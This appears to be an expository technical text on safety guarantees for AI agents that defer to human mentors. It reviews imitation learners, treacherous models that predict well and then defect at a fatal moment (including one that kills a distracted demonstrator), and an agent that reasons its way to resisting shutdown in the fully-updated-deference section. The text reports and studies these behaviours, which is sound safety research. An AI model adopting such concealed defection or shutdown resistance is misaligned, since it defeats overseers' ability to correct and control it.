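$$P(\text{the true model is in the plausible set at every step}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

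The true model is in the set whenever its weight is above α, because the cut-off is α times a sum of weights that never exceeds 1. The chance that its weight ever falls from w to α is at most α/w, by the argument about inverse weights from the discussion of merging.

The imitator's weights change only when the engineer acts. So unless somebody changes α, a true model that is in the set when the questions stop will still be there when they resume, however long the gap.

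With α at 0.001 and w at 0.1, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 0.99. Lowering α to 0.0001 cuts the maximum probability of losing it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but makes the query bound a thousand times larger.

Designers who overestimate w can lose the guarantee without noticing. If they believe w is 0.1 when it is really 0.0001, an α of 0.001 is ten times w, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w.

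We can also read α as a limit on how much other models may outweigh the true one. When α is 0.001, the true model stays in the set as long as the models ranked above it have no more than 999 times its weight.

### Many departures, one at a time

Learning is slow in the extreme case Cohen and colleagues describe, where each wrong model departs from the truth at a different step. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models, including the true one, and α is low enough to admit them all. The imitator has to ask at each of the first 999 steps, because each answer eliminates only one model. After 500 questions, the true model's weight has only doubled, from 0.001 to 0.002. If half the remaining models had been wrong at each step, ten questions would have been enough.

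The other two agents make mistakes here instead of asking. If both see the engineer's choice after every step, the one that averages its models follows a wrong model about 6.5 times in total. The one that acts on its most probable model could be wrong all 999 times if the model about to depart from the truth always had slightly more weight than the rest. The imitator makes no mistakes, but it needs 999 answers.

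The departures may also be so far apart that the imitator goes years without asking a question and still has more to ask. Suppose there are 40 wrong models, which depart at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The imitator asks 20 questions in its first million steps. It asks its 30th at about step 537 million and its 31st about 537 million steps later, which is 17 years at one step per second. During those years, the surviving models agree about every next step, yet the true model has only one eleventh of the weight. The total variation distance between the true model and each of the other ten is still 1, the maximum, because they are certain to differ eventually.

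### Is this a solution to inner alignment?

In February 2021, Cohen presented the imitation result on the Alignment Forum as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the goal its designers trained it for. The search for a good predictor might select a program that plans towards some other goal. Such a program, which the commenters called a treacherous model, could predict well to keep its weight up, then make a false prediction when this would best serve its goal.

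Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the number of questions could be enormous. He imagined N models and N dangerous decisions. In all but one of the decisions, every model except a single wrong one supports the correct action. In the remaining decision, all the wrong models support the same catastrophic action and only the true model does not. Exactly one model disagrees with the rest each time, so the agent can't tell when that model is right and has to ask all N times. If the models have equal weight w, N is 1/w, which would be extremely large for a realistic model of a person because w would be extremely small.

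Cohen conceded that the number of questions could be no better than this in the worst case, and that his proven bound was worse. But he thought most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so the true model's weight would grow exponentially at first. Only the treacherous models would then remain alongside the true one, and the number of further questions would depend on how much they outweighed it.

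Christiano replied that if the models were a trillion bits long, the true one might easily be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the treacherous model would start with about 10³⁰ times as much weight. Cohen's best guess was that the true model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a short program might first compute the longer program that describes a person, and then run it.

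Cohen also pointed out that a single treacherous model takes only one question to expose, however much weight it has. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be around 2¹⁰⁰ that are shorter, since anyone can pad a program with extra bits. If the padding changes nothing, all these variants diverge from the truth at the same time, and one answer removes them. But the imitator asks only if the true model is in its set, which would take an α below about 10⁻³⁰. Lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻³⁰ multiplies the query bound by 10⁸¹.

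Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many models to depart from the truth at the same time, because some moments matter more than others, so one question would expose many of them. Christiano thought capable treacherous models would avoid departing when many others did, and that an agent willing to ask only a billion questions could not guard against billions of such models. Cohen answered that a departure itself triggers the question. That is correct for the rule as he defined it, but Christiano's argument applies if the operators lose patience. Cohen mentioned that treacherous models might wait for the operators to raise α quietly after the billionth question.

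In the same discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a different rule for deterministic models and two actions. It assumes the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and all the treacherous models together have at most ε. The agent acts if the surviving models all agree, or if those for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε. Otherwise it asks. Each question roughly halves the surviving weight until it is close to ε, and each question after that eliminates at least one model. With ε at 0.001 and δ at one in a million, the first stage takes about 10 questions and the second at most about 1,000. Christiano accepted the result for people whose choices are deterministic. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow as the square of ε/δ, which would be a million here. He also saw a significant chance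 that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

### Networks that can't be compared

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", at first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by assuming a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayesian updating itself selects the models and can select a treacherous one. But Hubinger still saw most of the danger in how gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, differs from Bayesian updating. He compared gradient descent to a search that finds only the easiest model to reach, which leaves the agent with no other model to consult when that one stops matching the truth.

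Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starts. Hubinger expected such networks to behave alike, and Vlad Mikulik worried that they would make the same errors, as ensembles often do. Cohen agreed that this could happen and said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy added that running a treacherous model might also cause harm through physical side effects, which no rule about the model's predictions would prevent.

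In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later explained why they reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and co-authors.

Mikulik also noted how much depends on realizability, since the true model guarantees that the set contains a model that disagrees with the wrong ones. Suppose the engineer picks between two valves at random, each half the time, but the class has no model that always matches her. One model always gives the first valve a probability of 0.6. A late-departing model gives it 0.5 until the date it departs from the truth. If the two start with equal weights, the odds favour the late-departing model by 1,000 to 1 after about 340 of her choices. With α at 0.001, the 0.6 model then drops out and the imitator stops asking. When the date comes, the imitator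 follows the late-departing model. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator still stops asking, but after about 1,600 choices.

Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. The valve example shows how that could fail, because the model with the best record is the one that departs from the truth.

### When the wrong models depart together

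Koen Holtman, another commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a case where the true model is in the class and the danger comes from α. The agent has 10¹⁰ equally weighted models of a demonstrator who will smash it with a hammer if it misbehaves. Each wrong model contains a planner with a different goal, but every planner behaves as the demonstrator expects until she is first distracted, then kills her. Until that moment, all the models predict the same actions.

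If α is 10⁻⁴, the plausible set holds 10,000 of these models. If ties are broken at random, the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. When the moment comes, the models in the set agree on killing the demonstrator, so the agent doesn't ask. On the next step the models' goals diverge and the agent starts asking questions, but the demonstrator is dead. If α is 10⁻¹¹, the set includes every model. The true model disagrees with the killing, so the agent asks the demonstrator in time. This fits the theorem, which gives no guarantee when α is a million times w but gives at least a 90 percent guarantee when α is a tenth of w.

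Cohen replied to Holtman that queries would become infrequent but "well-timed". They are well timed only if the set still contains the true model, and an observer can't tell from the agent's silence whether it does. In Holtman's example, the agent asks nothing before the fatal moment under either value of α.

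## Is deference during early learning enough for safety?

Once an agent has nearly stopped asking questions, something else has to limit the harm it can do. The pessimistic agent remains cautious, but the imitator's only safeguard is that its earlier questions taught it to make choices similar to the demonstrator's.

Such limits can cover an agent's whole run, including the long stretches when it asks no questions, which suggests that early deference can be enough. However, a theorem shows that any learner whose query rate tends to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some settings, even if its mentor never would. Which result applies depends largely on how complicated the mentor's choices are.

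### A guarantee for the imitator's whole run

While the true model is in its plausible set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the engineer would. But asking the engineer can make an action somewhat more likely overall, because the engineer may then choose it. Suppose the engineer holds the pressure with probability 0.99 and raises it with probability 0.01, and the lowest probabilities assigned by any model in the plausible set are 0.5 for holding and 0.01 for raising. The imitator raises the pressure on its own with probability 0.01. It asks with the remaining probability of 0.49, and the engineer then raises the pressure one time in 100. The total probability of raising the pressure is 0.0149, which is 1.49 times the engineer's own probability.

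When the imitator queries with probability q at a step, any action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over a run, so if the query probabilities never add up to more than Q, no event can become more than $e^Q$ times as probable. The travel-agency imitator asked about 487 times, and setting Q = 487 gives a factor of about 10²¹¹. An event with probability 10⁻²²⁰ under the demonstrator would stay very improbable, but this argument gives no protection against an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

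Cohen and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require anyone to know Q. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound on the imitator's cubed query probabilities. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the plausible set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\bigl(\ln x - 3\ln\ln(1+x^{1/3})\bigr)^3},\qquad x=\frac{t^2 s}{27\,p}.$$

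The bound tends to zero as p does, so the imitator can't make an event likely if the demonstrator would make it unlikely enough. But p must be extremely small, because it enters the bound only through its logarithm. With s at about 5 × 10¹¹, as in the earlier example, the bound over 1,000 steps falls to 1 percent only if p is below about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Squaring that value of p divides the bound by only about eight. The simple argument gives a much tighter bound over so short a run, since 1,000 factors of at most 2 multiply to about 10³⁰¹. The theorem gives the tighter bound only in runs much longer than s steps, when the rarity of later questions starts to matter.

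The theorem from Cohen and colleagues is valuable mostly for the kind of guarantee it provides. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed a cap on how bad an outcome could be and then limited the average loss. Cohen and colleagues object that people keep the chance of devastating events below 1 percent, so a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent should worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 percent. Their theorem needs no such cap. If the demonstrator would never cause some event, the imitator won't either, as long as the true model stays in the set.

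Another condition, called fairness, is that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. An engineer who watches the gauge less closely because the agent made the last ten choices breaks this condition. So does a customer who treats the imitator's messages differently from the demonstrator's.

Whole-run guarantees also exist for agents that pursue reward. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the uncertainty in a very broad Bayesian prior to recognise when optimising is risky, and returns control to a trusted mentor when it is. Its total shortfall against the best mentor grows more slowly than time. Its optimising policy also doesn't trigger any given event with a short enough description before a mentor has, much as in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem. The paper leaves for future work computable approximations and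 ways to stop such an agent from building an unsafe successor.

### A limit on the harm of each action

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that involves no questions. An agent proposes actions, and a separate safeguard can reject them. Each theory in the safeguard's class gives the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the safeguard chooses its plausible set by the imitator's rule. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any plausible theory gives, for any action at any step.

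A simpler rule for independent observations uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.95 puts the chance of harm at 0.02, and another with a weight of 0.05 puts it at 0.5. The products are 0.019 and 0.025, so the safeguard uses the second theory's estimate, a 50 percent chance of harm. The weighted average over both theories is only 4.4 percent, which would pass a limit of 10 percent. The simpler rule's guarantee holds only after some number of observations, which the theorem doesn't give.

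They tested these rules in a game where the agent sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With α near 0 the safeguard rejected nearly everything, and with α near 1 it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. At large values of α it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of harm was 50 percent. The theorem holds, but in this small test the worst-case rule had no clear advantage over averaging.

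Limiting the risk of each action still allows risk to add up over many actions, even when the true theory is known. When a safeguard that knew the true theory accepted any action with up to a 10 percent chance of harm, many runs still ended in an explosion. Runs lasted up to 25 steps, and taking a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps leads to an explosion 93 percent of the time. Keeping the total risk below 1 percent over a million steps would require a limit of about one in 100 million per step.

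### A perfect mentor and a learner that fails

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) count that total directly. In their model, an action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

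To learn about situations it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between them and the ones it has. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what she would do in this one. The loss of safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if the engineer held the pressure steady when the boiler was at 4 bar, holding it steady at 4.1 bar can't be much more dangerous than whatever she would do at 4.1 bar.

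Even so, they prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1 as T grows. The mentor survives with certainty and the agent almost never does. The proof builds the worst case as follows:

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Divide this range into f equal sections, and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there.
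2. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. In a section without a query, the agent can only guess, and half its guesses are wrong.
3. At the borders between sections both actions are perfectly safe, so neighbouring sections can have opposite answers without violating local generalization. Away from the border, the risk of the wrong action rises with slope L to a peak of L/(2f), and it averages L/(4f).

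The last step is to choose f. Suppose the agent asks Q times and there are 2Q sections. At least half the sections never receive a query, so the agent takes the wrong action on roughly a quarter of all steps, with an average risk of L/(8Q) each time. Its chance of survival is then at most about

$$e^{-LT/(32Q)} .$$

For a million steps with L = 1, the chance of survival is 73 percent with 100,000 queries, 4 percent with 10,000, and about one in 37 trillion with 1,000. If Q grows more slowly than T, the ratio T/Q grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero. This requires the number of sections to lie between Q and T. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong on every step would survive at least 61 percent of the time.

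The theorem doesn't contradict the imitator's guarantees, which assume a fixed demonstrator as time increases. Here, the mentor's policy gets more complex as the horizon gets longer. With 20,000 sections, she could be following any of $2^{20000}$ policies. An imitator that weighted them equally would initially give the true one a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰²⁰. Its bound on queries would then allow it to ask at every one of the million steps, and it would be safe because it was still asking.

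### When the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn

Real mentors don't decide by independent coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can become both safe and self-sufficient if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of actions. A class of thresholds has dimension 1, and the construction with f sections has dimension f. A finite VC dimension is enough only if situations arrive somewhat at random. If an adversary can choose them freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is not finite, which fits the earlier example of the slowly warming boiler.

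Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. At each step it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every policy that got her answer wrong.
2. If it hasn't asked, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and sees which action that policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.

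Updating the weights keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, and the mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because regret is measured only against the mentor's performance.

If n features describe each situation, the number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, apart from a logarithm. A revised algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* changes these exponents to (2n+1)/(2n+2) and −1/(2n+2). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

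| | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, 2024 algorithm | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Regret, 2024 algorithm | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Queries, 2025 algorithm | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Regret, 2025 algorithm | 0.03 | 0.53 |

With ten features, an agent that asks on more than half its steps still has a regret bound above one half. The number of queries rises with the number of features because the agent needs answers from across the space of situations, and a space with more dimensions takes many more answers to cover. Both papers prove that the query rate tends to zero, but for a boiler with ten relevant readings, it would not get close to zero within the boiler's working life.

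With one feature, most of the 2024 algorithm's 100,000 queries are random, and the probability of a random query is 10 percent at every step. That probability depends on the length of the run, not on what the agent has learned. The query rate tends to zero only in the sense that longer runs have lower rates. Standard methods can remove the need to know the run's length in advance, and the rate then falls in stages. So the most general safety proof available for a learner that becomes self-sufficient describes an agent that keeps asking at random throughout the run, rather than one that asks early and then stops.

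### Mistakes that later rewards can't repair

The 2024 model scores an agent only on avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, and the agent cannot return from some states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state but follow their own paths, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. An agent that enters a permanent trap on its second step therefore loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

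Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with its mentor only from the situation the agent has already reached. The paper counts Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem among them. An agent that has burst its boiler can still match the mentor in this comparison, because the mentor could do no better with a burst boiler.

The proof of the stronger guarantee treats any departure from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. When the agent copies an answer from a similar state, its chance of leaving that path is at most L times the distance between the states. The algorithm already keeps the total of these chances small. A departure can lose at most T steps of reward, so the regret is at most about T times that total. In the case with one feature, the total is about 0.03, and the agent loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The loss per step tends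 to zero as runs get longer.

The paper acknowledges that its agent has to measure exactly how far a new state is from the old ones, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists, and the alarms that Lee and Har tested on robots missed many failures. The agent also has to know the class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. Starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

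### Mentors who make mistakes or leave

No guarantee that compares an agent with its mentor protects against the mentor's own mistakes. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, she has about a 63 percent chance of causing one within a million steps, and so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

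Bad advice can also leave a learner worse off than no advice. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested Bayesian learners on data from flawed experts. One kind of expert showed the best outcome with some probability and otherwise picked at random among the alternatives. In the worst case, this data gave the learner no benefit. An adversarial expert could make the learner lose more than it would have without expert data, by convincing it that it was in a completely different world. An agent that defers mainly at the start is most exposed to this, because the mentor's early answers shape its later behavior.

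A reliable mentor can also leave. Suppose the engineer holds the pressure 90 percent of the time, and the imitator watches 500 of her choices before it takes over. The odds are then about 10⁸⁰ to 1 against a rival model in which she holds it half the time, so with α at 10⁻¹⁴ that model is far outside the plausible set. A new engineer then replaces her and does hold it half the time, perhaps because the boiler is older. Unless some plausible model allows for a change of engineer, the imitator never asks the new engineer anything and goes on imitating her predecessor.

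### Fully updated deference

Researchers have had a similar dispute over agents that are uncertain of their goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to two research groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley, favours agents that try to satisfy human preferences without being sure what those preferences are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, replied with what it calls the problem of fully updated deference.

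An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. In an example with invented numbers, an agent gives equal weight to three possible goals and believes that its operators know the right one. If it acts at once on a compromise between the three, it expects to achieve 0.4 by the true goal. If it lets the operators shut it down, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 0.7. The agent prefers shutdown to acting at once. But it expects to achieve 0.95 if it avoids shutdown, learns the goal by watching the operators, and then pursues it more effectively than they can.

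If the true goal is among the agent's three candidates, the agent is right to resist, because 0.95 is better than 0.7 for the operators too and they have no reason to want the shutdown. But if the operators have a fourth goal, the agent's plan might be worth only 0.1 to them. The agent would still resist, because no evidence can convince it of a goal to which it gives zero probability. This is the same problem of confident error, but about goals instead of the world.

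Critics of the goal-uncertainty approach accept much of that diagnosis but think it supports their side. Designers want an agent to defer because they might have specified its prior badly, but deference that comes from that same prior disappears when the prior is bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey that found such a failure. An agent with a wrong prior about how rational people are, or about what they value, can keep resisting correction within the framework meant to prevent this.

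Others reply that an agent would take a long time to reach this limit. A participant in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is still information to gain, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. If human preferences are complicated enough, an agent might have something to learn from people for as long as anyone needs it to defer. Designers could use that time to better understand how people's choices relate to their values.

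The reply that early deference is enough is somewhat persuasive for an agent that is merely ignorant, but much less so for one that expects to learn quickly. In the example, the agent resists shutdown because of what it expects to know later. A long period before its models agree therefore helps only if the agent also expects that period to be long, or cares little about what happens afterward. Designers can't count on a long period either, because the models in a badly specified class can come to agree as fast as those in a well-specified one.

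This form of the argument doesn't apply to the imitator because it doesn't choose actions for their consequences, but it still stops asking questions once its models agree.

Some designs therefore don't rely on uncertainty for deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from task performance and gives the safety terms, including one for deference, priority over the task reward. Such an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone even if it is certain what people want. The paper proves that this priority holds despite limited error in learning and planning, if people are reasonably vigilant. *The Veto Variable* also describes a proposal by Thornley for an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs. This agent would accept correction even if it were certain of its goal, but it wouldn't necessarily ask for correction, so somebody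 else would have to notice when it was needed.

### A minimum rate of questions

The simplest way to keep an agent asking is to set a minimum query probability, as both of Plaut and colleagues' algorithms do. In the example of the new engineer, a minimum of one question in 1,000 steps lets the imitator find out that something has changed, but only slowly. Each answer supplies about half a nat of evidence for the model that fits her, and that model returns to the plausible set after about 300 answers, or 300,000 steps.

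Testing the imitator's current model against the answers works better than waiting for the weights to shift. The new engineer might hold the pressure on only 10 of the first 20 occasions. Under the old model, the chance of 10 or fewer is about seven in a million. Collecting 20 answers takes 20,000 steps at the same floor.

Asking the mentor at random helps mainly through the information the agent gains, because a question is unlikely to fall on the step where it is most needed. If a single step in a long run is catastrophic, a 1 percent floor on the chance of asking gives a 1 percent chance that the mentor is in charge at that step. In the construction with independent sections, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 4 percent with a 1 percent floor and at most 73 percent with a 10 percent floor. The floor does keep these limits from getting worse as the run gets longer.

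It also takes up the mentor's time indefinitely. A 1 percent floor means 10,000 questions in a million steps, nearly all of them about choices the agent would have got right.

### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

Designers could instead make the agent require more agreement among its models before it stops asking when more is at risk. Suppose asking a question causes a loss of 0.01. If a model that disagrees with the others predicts a loss of 0.5, asking is worthwhile once that model has 2 percent of the weight. If it predicts a loss of 1,000, a weight of 0.001 percent is enough.

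The imitator could do this by using an α of 10⁻⁷ for routine choices and 10⁻¹⁴ for serious ones. The chance of losing the true model is at most α/w for each α separately, so the stricter guarantee still covers the serious choices. By the rough estimate for the travel agency, the smaller α doubles the number of questions before the models agree, but the imitator asks the extra questions only about serious choices.

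Deciding which choices are serious is difficult. If the agent judges the stakes using only its current plausible set, a danger that only an excluded model predicts will never trigger the stricter threshold. For example, an agent that has dropped the cracked-seam model will see raising the pressure as routine. The agent could use every model to judge the stakes, but for any action, some model in a broad enough class predicts disaster. Or the designers could list the serious choices themselves, such as any pressure above 6 bar. They would then be doing part of the work that deferring to a mentor was meant to spare them, although listing dangerous controls is much easier than listing every bad outcome.

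### Forgetting

An agent can also stay uncertain by giving old evidence less weight. Before each new observation, it multiplies its accumulated log-odds by a forgetting factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, an observation has about a third of its original weight after 100 more, so the agent relies mostly on the last hundred or so.

Each flip supplies an average of 0.0204 nats of evidence for the fair coin over its rival at 0.6. Without forgetting, this evidence grows without limit. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, it levels off at 0.0204/0.01, or about 2.04 nats, which gives odds of nearly 8 to 1. The rival therefore keeps about 11 percent of the weight however long the agent watches, though chance usually moves that figure between roughly 3 and 35 percent. An agent with β at 0.95 that asked whenever both models were plausible would keep asking on about three quarters of all flips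 indefinitely, even though the coin never changes.

Forgetting helps when the world does change. In the example of the two engineers, the evidence for the old one would level off at about 37 nats instead of reaching 184, and the model that fits the new engineer would return to the plausible set after about six of her answers instead of 300. But the imitator gets those answers only if it asks for them. If it forgets only when it receives an answer, it stops forgetting once it stops asking, so forgetting has to be combined with a floor or continue between questions.

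Forgetting also removes the guarantee that the earlier results depend on. In an ordinary Bayesian agent, the true model's weight will probably never fall far below its starting value. In an agent that forgets, an unlucky run of observations can push that weight far down at any time. In the coin example, the weight drops below 5 percent on roughly three flips in 10,000, however long the agent has been learning, and an agent with β at 0.95 then acts on the wrong model alone without asking.

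The agent forgets dangers at the same rate as everything else. If the boiler's relief valve jams once and this gives the agent 10 nats of evidence that it can jam, only half a nat remains after 300 more observations. With a longer memory, the agent would retain that evidence for longer, but it would also be slower to notice a new engineer. The designers could exempt rare and serious events from forgetting if they can identify them in advance.
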